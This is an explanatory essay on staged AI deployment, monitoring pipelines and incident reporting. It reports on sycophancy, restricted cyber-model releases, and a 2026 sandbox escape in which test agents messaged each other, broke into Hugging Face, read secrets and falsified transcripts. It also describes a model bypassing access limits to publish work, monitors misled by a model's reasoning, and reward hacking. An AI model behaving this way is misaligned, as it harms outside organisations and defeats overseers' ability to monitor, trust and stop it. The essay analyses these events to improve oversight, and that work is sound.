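The count has to include crashes that other drivers caused, because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The human rate is only a rough benchmark for a robotaxi because it covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving out motorcycles would make the benchmark stricter and increase the mileage needed. The company would presumably also change its software many times over that distance, so part of the record would come from versions no longer on the road.

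Injury figures would be much stronger evidence than death figures. At the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used, 270 million miles would produce about 208 reported injuries but only about three deaths, so luck could easily explain a reduction in deaths but not a large reduction in injuries.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honesty or their own good. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Because the problem wasn't rare, a small trial should have been able to find it, and OpenAI had run one.

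OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test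 for it in its launch process.

So OpenAI had good numbers and a few uneasy experts, and it launched because of the numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably have made the same decision look even safer, because OpenAI was measuring what people liked, and people like flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, which has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI therefore needed to check for sycophancy, rather than learn from the public that it was bad.

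The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone by Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

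OpenAI fully reversed the update five days after first releasing it, which is fast by the standards of most industries. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a very large number of them could have used the flattering version in that time. The rollback couldn't take back any advice that version had given. OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, more than it had seen even a year earlier.

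A slower rollout would probably have helped. Five percent of 500 million is 25 million people, which should be plenty to produce the complaints that alerted OpenAI on Sunday, with far fewer people exposed. The earlier A/B test didn't reveal the problem partly because it relied on aggregate measures such as ratings and usage, which looked fine.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an opt-in stage where users can give direct feedback before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. This last commitment matters most, because the next small trial may also produce good results while a few experts have concerns.

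### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 companies started to restrict their most capable models for a different reason. The models had become very good at finding flaws in software. Sometimes the American government made the decision for them. The table lists the main cases.

| Model | Who decided | Who got access | Main purpose of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | A few trusted organizations | Keep the capability from attackers |
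| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | The US government | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Keep the capability from attackers while helping defenders |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 customers the government had approved | Allow a security review before wider release |
| Astra's strongest cyber features (September) | OpenAI | A small group of testers | Keep the capability from attackers |
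| Gemini 4 Argon (September 30) | Google | Vetted cyber defenders, with early access for the US government | Give defenders a head start and improve the safeguards |

Anthropic warned early in the year that malicious hackers could use Mythos's skill at finding flaws to carry out attacks (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). It voluntarily kept Mythos Preview restricted. In June it unveiled Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it presented as a safer version of Mythos. Days later it took both offline to comply with a Trump administration directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them.

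On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected defenders, which put the stronger model back in use while the safer one, Fable 5, stayed offline for the time being. This makes more sense as a way to help defenders, who have more use for the stronger model, than as a way to keep the most dangerous capability out of circulation. A small vetted group is also much easier to control than the general public.

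Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, doubted that the government had a factual basis for acting against Fable. He had reviewed an analysis of research on the model by Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing. The risks he found were all present in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, the restriction deprived honest customers of a useful product even though attackers could get nearly the same capabilities elsewhere.

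OpenAI announced the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol the same day. It said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. But it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks, and said it didn't want this kind of government process to become the long-term default.

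An executive order Trump had signed earlier in June gave the administration some formal basis for getting involved. It created a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it described participation as voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

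Trahan's complaint is about legitimacy, so it would be valid even if every decision had been wise. A similar complaint applies to companies that choose their own partners, though a company choosing its customers isn't exercising state power.

OpenAI handled Astra differently, by limiting access to its strongest cyber features. According to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI planned to release the model broadly with safeguards and reserve those features for a small group of testers. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level the company calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. An OpenAI vice president said that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

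This spares most customers a wait, but it relies heavily on the safeguards. An attacker has to steal a withheld model or get past the vetting to use it, but if everyone has access to a guarded version, the attacker only has to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes flag legitimate work as misuse. They might slow or stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems.

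Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon served all three purposes more explicitly. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Google was still using feedback from early testers to adjust the guardrails for everyone else. Paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next.

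The defenders got the model through the Fairwind Program, in which Google DeepMind checks the background of each organization that applies, including its security history. Partners may give access only to internal security teams, must track which employees use the model, and can't share or resell it. Vetting like this also makes the stage easier to reverse, since the developer knows who has the model and can cut off one partner without affecting the others.

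Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, after a restricted stage of 13 days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). That may be long enough to tune a filter, but it seems short for giving defenders a head start. Early testers had used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, which exposed sensitive personal information. Zorz noted that Google did not say whether anyone had repaired the flaw, and hospitals don't all install updates within two weeks. Defenders keep some advantage after the 13 days if the public version's guardrails hold, because only defenders have the version without guardrails.

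### Attackers who wait

Some experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey pointed out that bad actors can wait for full release before attempting anything serious. This is a strong objection to treating an early stage without misuse as evidence that nobody will misuse the model. It is a much weaker objection to using stages to give defenders a head start, since attackers who wait give defenders that time. Whether the delay helps depends on what defenders fix before full release.

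Attackers may not have to wait for a restricted model's wider release, though, because downloadable models may catch up with it. If that takes six months, a capability that a company restricts in April would be available by October in a model that anyone can download without vetting and whose safeguards users can remove. A company that kept its model restricted for a year would then spend the last six months withholding from honest customers what attackers could already get elsewhere.

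The real delay could be longer or shorter, depending on how fast both groups of developers improve and whether the ones who publish weights keep doing so. A restricted model may also be further ahead than the public models that researchers can compare. Still, defenders would be wise to assume they have only months. A hospital system that needs two years to replace its old software won't be ready, however carefully the leading companies choose their partners.

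Several of the surveyed experts also thought that staging does little for a model whose weights the developer will eventually publish. They are right that staging can't keep a capability from attackers once the weights are public. But offering the model as a hosted service first can expose accidental flaws while the developer can still correct them. It also gives defenders some warning, and could lead the developer to decide against publishing.

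One expert worried that restricting early access would create inequality. Vetted programs tend to favour organizations that already have a relationship with the company. For example, organizations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the alternatives as frontier models that may be expensive and hard to control, or smaller open-weight models that may struggle with complicated repairs. This description is plausible, though Google is selling a product. If it is accurate, defenders outside such programs are at a disadvantage. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software that thousands of companies depend on may need the help more than a large bank.

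The experts also worried about false assurance, in which a stage fails to reveal a major risk and leaves the developer more confident than before. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, when the A/B test gave OpenAI a reason to overrule its own testers. A developer can reduce this danger by deciding in advance how many uses it needs to observe before treating the absence of a harm as evidence of safety.

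Staged deployment was not on the survey's list of eight priority measures, although most of the experts considered it technically feasible. The measures they rated most highly included reporting incidents and near misses, assessing risks before deployment, and having outsiders audit a model before release. Only a quarter of the people invited to the survey took part, and few participants worked in industry. They also had to assume that each measure was required by law and overseen by a competent regulator. Most 2026 releases met neither condition, so the ratings may be too high for every measure on the list.

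## Monitoring systems in use

A developer learns from a stage of release only if it notices what goes wrong. It does this mostly through monitoring, which means examining a system's use or behaviour while the system runs. Developers monitor both to find problems they can fix and to stop harm in progress, but a monitor that is good enough for the first purpose may be useless for the second.

In observe and mitigate, the observing can be slow and incomplete. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in a thousand, and the developer checks a random 1 percent of 100 million conversations a week after they took place. It will find about a thousand examples, enough to work out the cause, but the flaw will also have affected about 99,000 conversations that nobody checked. The developer can accept that if the flaw only produced silly answers about pizza.

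If only one of those conversations helps someone make a weapon, the sample would miss it 99 times in 100, and finding it a week later might be too late. To stop it, a monitor has to cover every conversation, act quickly and work the first time. Such a monitor is a precautionary safeguard, even though it runs during ordinary use. The developer has to decide what it should detect before anyone has seen the harm, which requires the kind of forecast that OpenAI got partly wrong with GPT-3.

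Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic often reviewed tests of its models afterwards when it needed to monitor them in real time. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. During some of those tests, its models had broken into real organizations' systems, and nobody noticed for months.

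### From alarm to response

Monitoring usually starts with a program that scores each message or action for signs of harm. If the score is high enough, the system escalates the case to a slower, more accurate check, and eventually to a human reviewer, who decides whether the alarm is real. Somebody then has to act on that decision, for instance by blocking a request, closing an account or switching the model off. If detection, escalation, review and response each work 90 percent of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain works only about 66 percent of the time.

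Monitors can examine what users type, what models answer, and the chain of thought, which is the text many models write while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But researchers worry that changes in training could make the text less informative.

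A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of three break-ins. The monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried the company most, because they were misled by Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the same kind of behaviour. They block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person.

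A system that blocks first and has a person review the case later can act without waiting for the reviewer. But every false alarm interrupts someone's legitimate work, and when a harm is rare, nearly all alarms are false.

### Ten dangerous conversations in a hundred million

Suppose 10 out of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It will still raise about 100,000 false alarms and only 9 true ones, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by ten million to one.

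A second check can remove most of the false alarms. For example, a check that examines only the conversations the detector flagged might confirm 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Detector alone | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9 | 8.1 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 124 |
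| Human review at five minutes an alarm | 8,300 hours | 84 hours |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 1 | 1.9 |

A popular chatbot may have 100 million conversations in a day. With the detector alone, the company would need more than a thousand full-time reviewers. Adding the second check would reduce that to about eleven, but they would still see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one and may start to dismiss the real ones too.

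If the second check uses 100 times as much computation per conversation as the detector, running it on the flagged 0.1 percent adds about 10 percent to the computation the detector already uses. Running it on every conversation would take 100 times as much computation as the detector does. This is the reason to run the detector first and use the second check only on the conversations it flags.

Adding a second check of this kind also means missing more dangerous conversations, because it can't recover anything the detector let through and it loses some of what the detector caught. The developer can compensate by making the detector more sensitive. If the detector caught 99 percent of the dangerous conversations but flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones, the two checks together would catch about 8.9 dangerous conversations instead of 8.1. They would also raise 10,000 false alarms, which would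 add about 750 hours of human review. That extra work would be worthwhile for a harm as severe as a biological attack, but not for a spam message.

The example optimistically assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the detector. Both may flag a security researcher studying malware. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem after the July intrusion into its systems. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from the attacker. The staff used an open-weight model instead. A false alarm can therefore do much more harm than wasting five minutes of a reviewer's time.

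Anthropic has published the results of a two-stage search it ran after finding that its models had broken into outside systems. It scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, that the scan flagged. Anthropic found four incidents, all of which it already knew about, and no others of similar or greater severity. That is roughly one incident per 120 million records, which is rarer than in the example.

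The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain. An earlier, narrower search excluded the records that contained the fourth incident.

### An hour's delay and a fifth of the computing

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives unusually specific figures for a monitoring system that is meant to stop harm during the company's own research. Detectors that use little compute inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

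OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between uses.

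If everything goes to plan, up to an hour may pass between the system detecting something and a person stopping it. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in an attack that lasted about a weekend, or around 350 an hour at an even pace. A pause after an hour would have prevented most of that attack, but it would be far too late for a harm that takes one action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal.

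The overhead also gives a developer a reason to leave some activity unmonitored. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated this monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were its staff's use of its best models and the largest training runs. That was a sensible way to save computation, but the worst incident happened outside those activities. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all training by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of tools.

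### The long-running model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI published an account of a model it had built to work alone for long periods. It had paused the model, then restored it to limited use among its staff. The model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. It kept trying when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user, and OpenAI thinks this persistence made it both useful and harder to contain.

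In one OpenAI test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the general task instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model worked for an hour to get past the restrictions on outside access, then made the public submission. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the result, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from an Anthropic model. The harm was trivial, and the result arguably helped the field, but OpenAI couldn't undo the disclosure.

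Episodes like this led OpenAI to pause the model, turn the failures into tests and start monitoring whole tasks. OpenAI also trained the model further, partly to improve its memory for instructions, because it had found that its models remembered them less well during long tasks. Checking single actions was not enough because each could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the overall result. The new monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

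In OpenAI's replay of earlier failures, one of the missed actions it rated low severity looks more like a near miss. The model had issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. A replay is also an imperfect test, since the model may not misbehave the same way twice. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is better evidence that the safeguards work. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

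OpenAI presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment, which is mostly fair, since the company caught the failures while few people had access to the model.

### The intrusion on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. The models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI runs such tests without the safeguards it uses for customers, to find out the most a model can do. It ran many agents at once, which are copies of a model that act on their own with software tools. The agents were supposed to work separately and have no direct access to the internet.

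OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that dates the main events and decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a message for other agents | No recorded response |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were |
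| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 4–7 | Agents' activity brought down an internal service, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | It rebuilt the service with tighter access and resumed hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and began exchanging messages again | It did not notice |
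| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | It did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown AI system | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool raised another alarm | It began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20–21 | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | It informed Hugging Face and then the public |

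Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, using AI to separate real signals from routine noise in its security records. It closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI did not know that the model was its own.

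Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them, and they thought Hugging Face's systems might show how it worked.

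Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of July 7 to 13. Their assignment did not cover the company's earlier warnings or its own investigation, so the public has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody acted in May and June.

### Why the warnings did not stop the work

OpenAI's monitoring failed at a different step each time. In May, somebody saw the behaviour, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. In June, staff detected and escalated the behaviour, and responders worked out that the agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. In July, staff treated the outage as an ordinary security breach, repaired the service and restarted the tests. The repair cleared the agents'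 messages, but the agents began exchanging them again within about a day.

That last decision shows how observe and mitigate can go wrong even when a developer responds to what it observes. OpenAI observed a failure, fixed what it took to be the cause and carried on. The hole in the service was a real problem, but the fix did not address two others, the agents' willingness to look for holes and their ability to share what they found.

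OpenAI had already invested in monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. In the excerpts OpenAI published, one agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continues, while others recognize it as hacking and refuse to join. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

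That is plausible but somewhat flattering, because by August OpenAI knew exactly what kind of behaviour it had missed, and it is easier to build a monitor for a known incident than for the next one. Paging someone also helps only if they act on it. The June alarm came two weeks before the break-in and reached people who had the authority to advise stopping.

The new rule about what to do when in doubt may therefore matter more than the new detectors. In June the run continued because staff didn't think they had to stop it. OpenAI now expects them to pause unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The rule would have mattered on July 19 as well, when the alarm came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests more than five hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI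 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder who can interfere with that tool may be able to prevent later alarms.

The records can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the records its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements may be true if the monitors use a separate record, but a developer should confirm this before relying on the monitors.

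After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It isolated its test environments more strictly and began writing clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that it monitored the model's full sequences of actions and reasoning, and that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

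OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could".

### Harm before release

Testing can cause harm, although people who argue for learning from deployment treat it as the safer but less informative alternative. In OpenAI's test, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Monitoring that starts when the first customer gets access starts too late, because it misses training and testing.

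Other companies soon found similar cases. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of these to April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's records for up to seven months, though most of it took only a day to find once the company began looking.

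Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. That warning is useful to anyone who has 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false.

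Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like other companies' models. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, an outside firm. Irregular also built the tests in Anthropic's first three cases (Willison, 2026).

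These disclosures are observe and mitigate working across an industry, since one company's report led another to look and then to change its practices. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task is solvable, to state which systems are off limits, and to run a monitor that ends the test if the model goes beyond them. But the companies learned all this from break-ins at organizations that had no part in the tests. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the government can't wait for "a more consequential incident" before it sets standards for testing, containment and disclosure. (Whether a company must report such an event at present depends on the law where it operates.)

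Monitoring can begin even earlier, during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its training exercises properly. The company discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from an earlier version of the model. A rollback is least disruptive at this stage because nobody relies on the model yet.

By spring, though, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises as faulty. Even after that, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed exercises in use too long.

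If a model loses reward when a monitor catches it misbehaving during training, it can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, a problem Wentworth also saw in human feedback. Anthropic modified the live monitor it uses during training to avoid creating this incentive.

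## Reporting incidents and near misses

A developer can find its own failures through monitoring, but other developers learn from them only if someone shares the information. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots about the danger, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

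### What a report has to contain

A warning from United would have helped TWA only if it had explained the misunderstanding. A report that an aircraft had flown too low near Dulles would have been accurate but almost useless. A good incident report gives the time and sequence of events, the system and version involved, and any harm that occurred or nearly occurred. It also explains how someone noticed the problem, which safeguards failed and what has changed since. The cause is usually the most useful part and takes the longest to establish, so it makes sense to ask for a short report quickly and a fuller one later.

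California's SB 53 requires very little information in an incident report. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer may amend its report but doesn't have to.

A company could fill in that form truthfully about the Hugging Face intrusion and still leave out the detail its competitors most needed, which is how the agents got out of their sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI's agents used a flaw in the internal service that fetched software packages for them. Any company with a similar service would want to check it for the same flaw.

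The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, requires much more. Signatories report the chain of events, their root cause analysis, their response, and any related patterns they have found, including data on near misses. They send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

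### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

A few reports can change practice, as they did with the vaccine RotaShield. American regulators licensed it in August 1998 against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and 1 of about 4,600 infants given a placebo had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

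Doctors and others then sent reports to VAERS, a national system where anyone can report an illness after vaccination. By July 1999 it held 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, from about 1.5 million doses. Unvaccinated infants get the condition too, so the 15 cases alone didn't show that the vaccine was responsible. But the reports included dates, and 12 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, which was unlikely to be a coincidence.

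That month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine, before it had proof, and started proper studies. The manufacturer withdrew the product in October. The studies later found a risk of roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated, too small for a trial of 10,000 to have much chance of establishing. Two companies developed replacements, and each tested its vaccine on more than 60,000 infants before licensing.

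This is about as well as observe and mitigate can work. It depended on reports that recorded the timing, an agency that read them together, and a product that doctors could stop using at once.

### Four ways of collecting reports

VAERS pools reports from many people who each see one case. Other systems use news coverage, confidential accounts from insiders, or reports required by law.

| Source of reports | What it does well | What it tends to miss |
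|---|---|---|
| News stories, collected in a public database | Anyone can search it, and companies can't keep an event out | Causes, near misses and anything no journalist heard about |
| Confidential reports from people who were there | Near misses, mistakes and the reasons for them | How often the events happen |
| Reports that the law requires | Serious events that a company would prefer to hide | Whatever falls outside the definition |
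| Reports from individual users, pooled | Harms that look like bad luck in any single case | Harms that users don't notice or don't connect to the product |

The nonprofit AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely mainly on news reports. They are good for finding out that a kind of harm has happened, but the number of entries partly reflects journalists' interest. Journalists sometimes find what companies haven't disclosed. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters connected OpenAI in September 2026 to an incident that May in which agents had hijacked a German website.

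The TWA crash led to the best-known confidential reporting system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff can call the reporter with questions before they remove the names and circulate the lessons. The system has received more than a million reports. NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events pilots report.

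Pooled reports have the same weakness, but there is a partial way round it. Drug-safety researchers compare the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about others, using the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that mention a particular harm, and b is the number that mention other problems. c and d are the same counts for all other products. If 30 of 1,000 complaints about a new chatbot version mention delusions, compared with 100 of 20,000 about earlier versions, the ratio is 3 percent divided by 0.5 percent, or 6. A common rule of thumb is to investigate further when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test indicates that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

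If users report only one problem in twenty, the ratio stays the same as long as they underreport every kind of problem equally, but they often don't. A news story about chatbots and delusions might prompt hundreds of people to report that harm about the version they are using. The ratio also can't reveal a harm that every version causes equally often. So the method could detect that a new model makes more of its users mentally ill than the last one did, but it might miss the harm that chatbots do in general.

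### How much goes unreported

In a 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir measured how often the side effects of medicines go unreported. The studies compared the number of side effects that doctors had reported with the number that researchers found or estimated by other means. The median estimate was that 94 percent had gone unreported. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

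Those figures come from doctors, who are trained to notice side effects and in many countries have had an official reporting form for decades. Chatbot users are unlikely to report a larger share of harms. If a developer hears about only 6 percent of cases, the upper bound on the rate of a harm that nobody has reported in n uses rises from 3/n to about 50/n. A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence of safety, although a cluster of reports can be good evidence of a problem.

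### The rules in force

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence that can inform later policy. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that include incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of a reportable incident almost word for word but gives developers less time to report.

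| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Reportable events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
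| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
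| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. These duties cover the most capable general-purpose models. The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it will have little practical effect until the requirements for those systems begin to apply.

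New York's rule on when the reporting period starts may matter more than its shorter deadline. In California the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that avoids investigating an alarm might argue that it never discovered an incident. In New York it also starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI's responders traced an alarm to the hacking test two weeks before the break-in. A rule like New York's would at least have made someone consider what they already had reason to believe.

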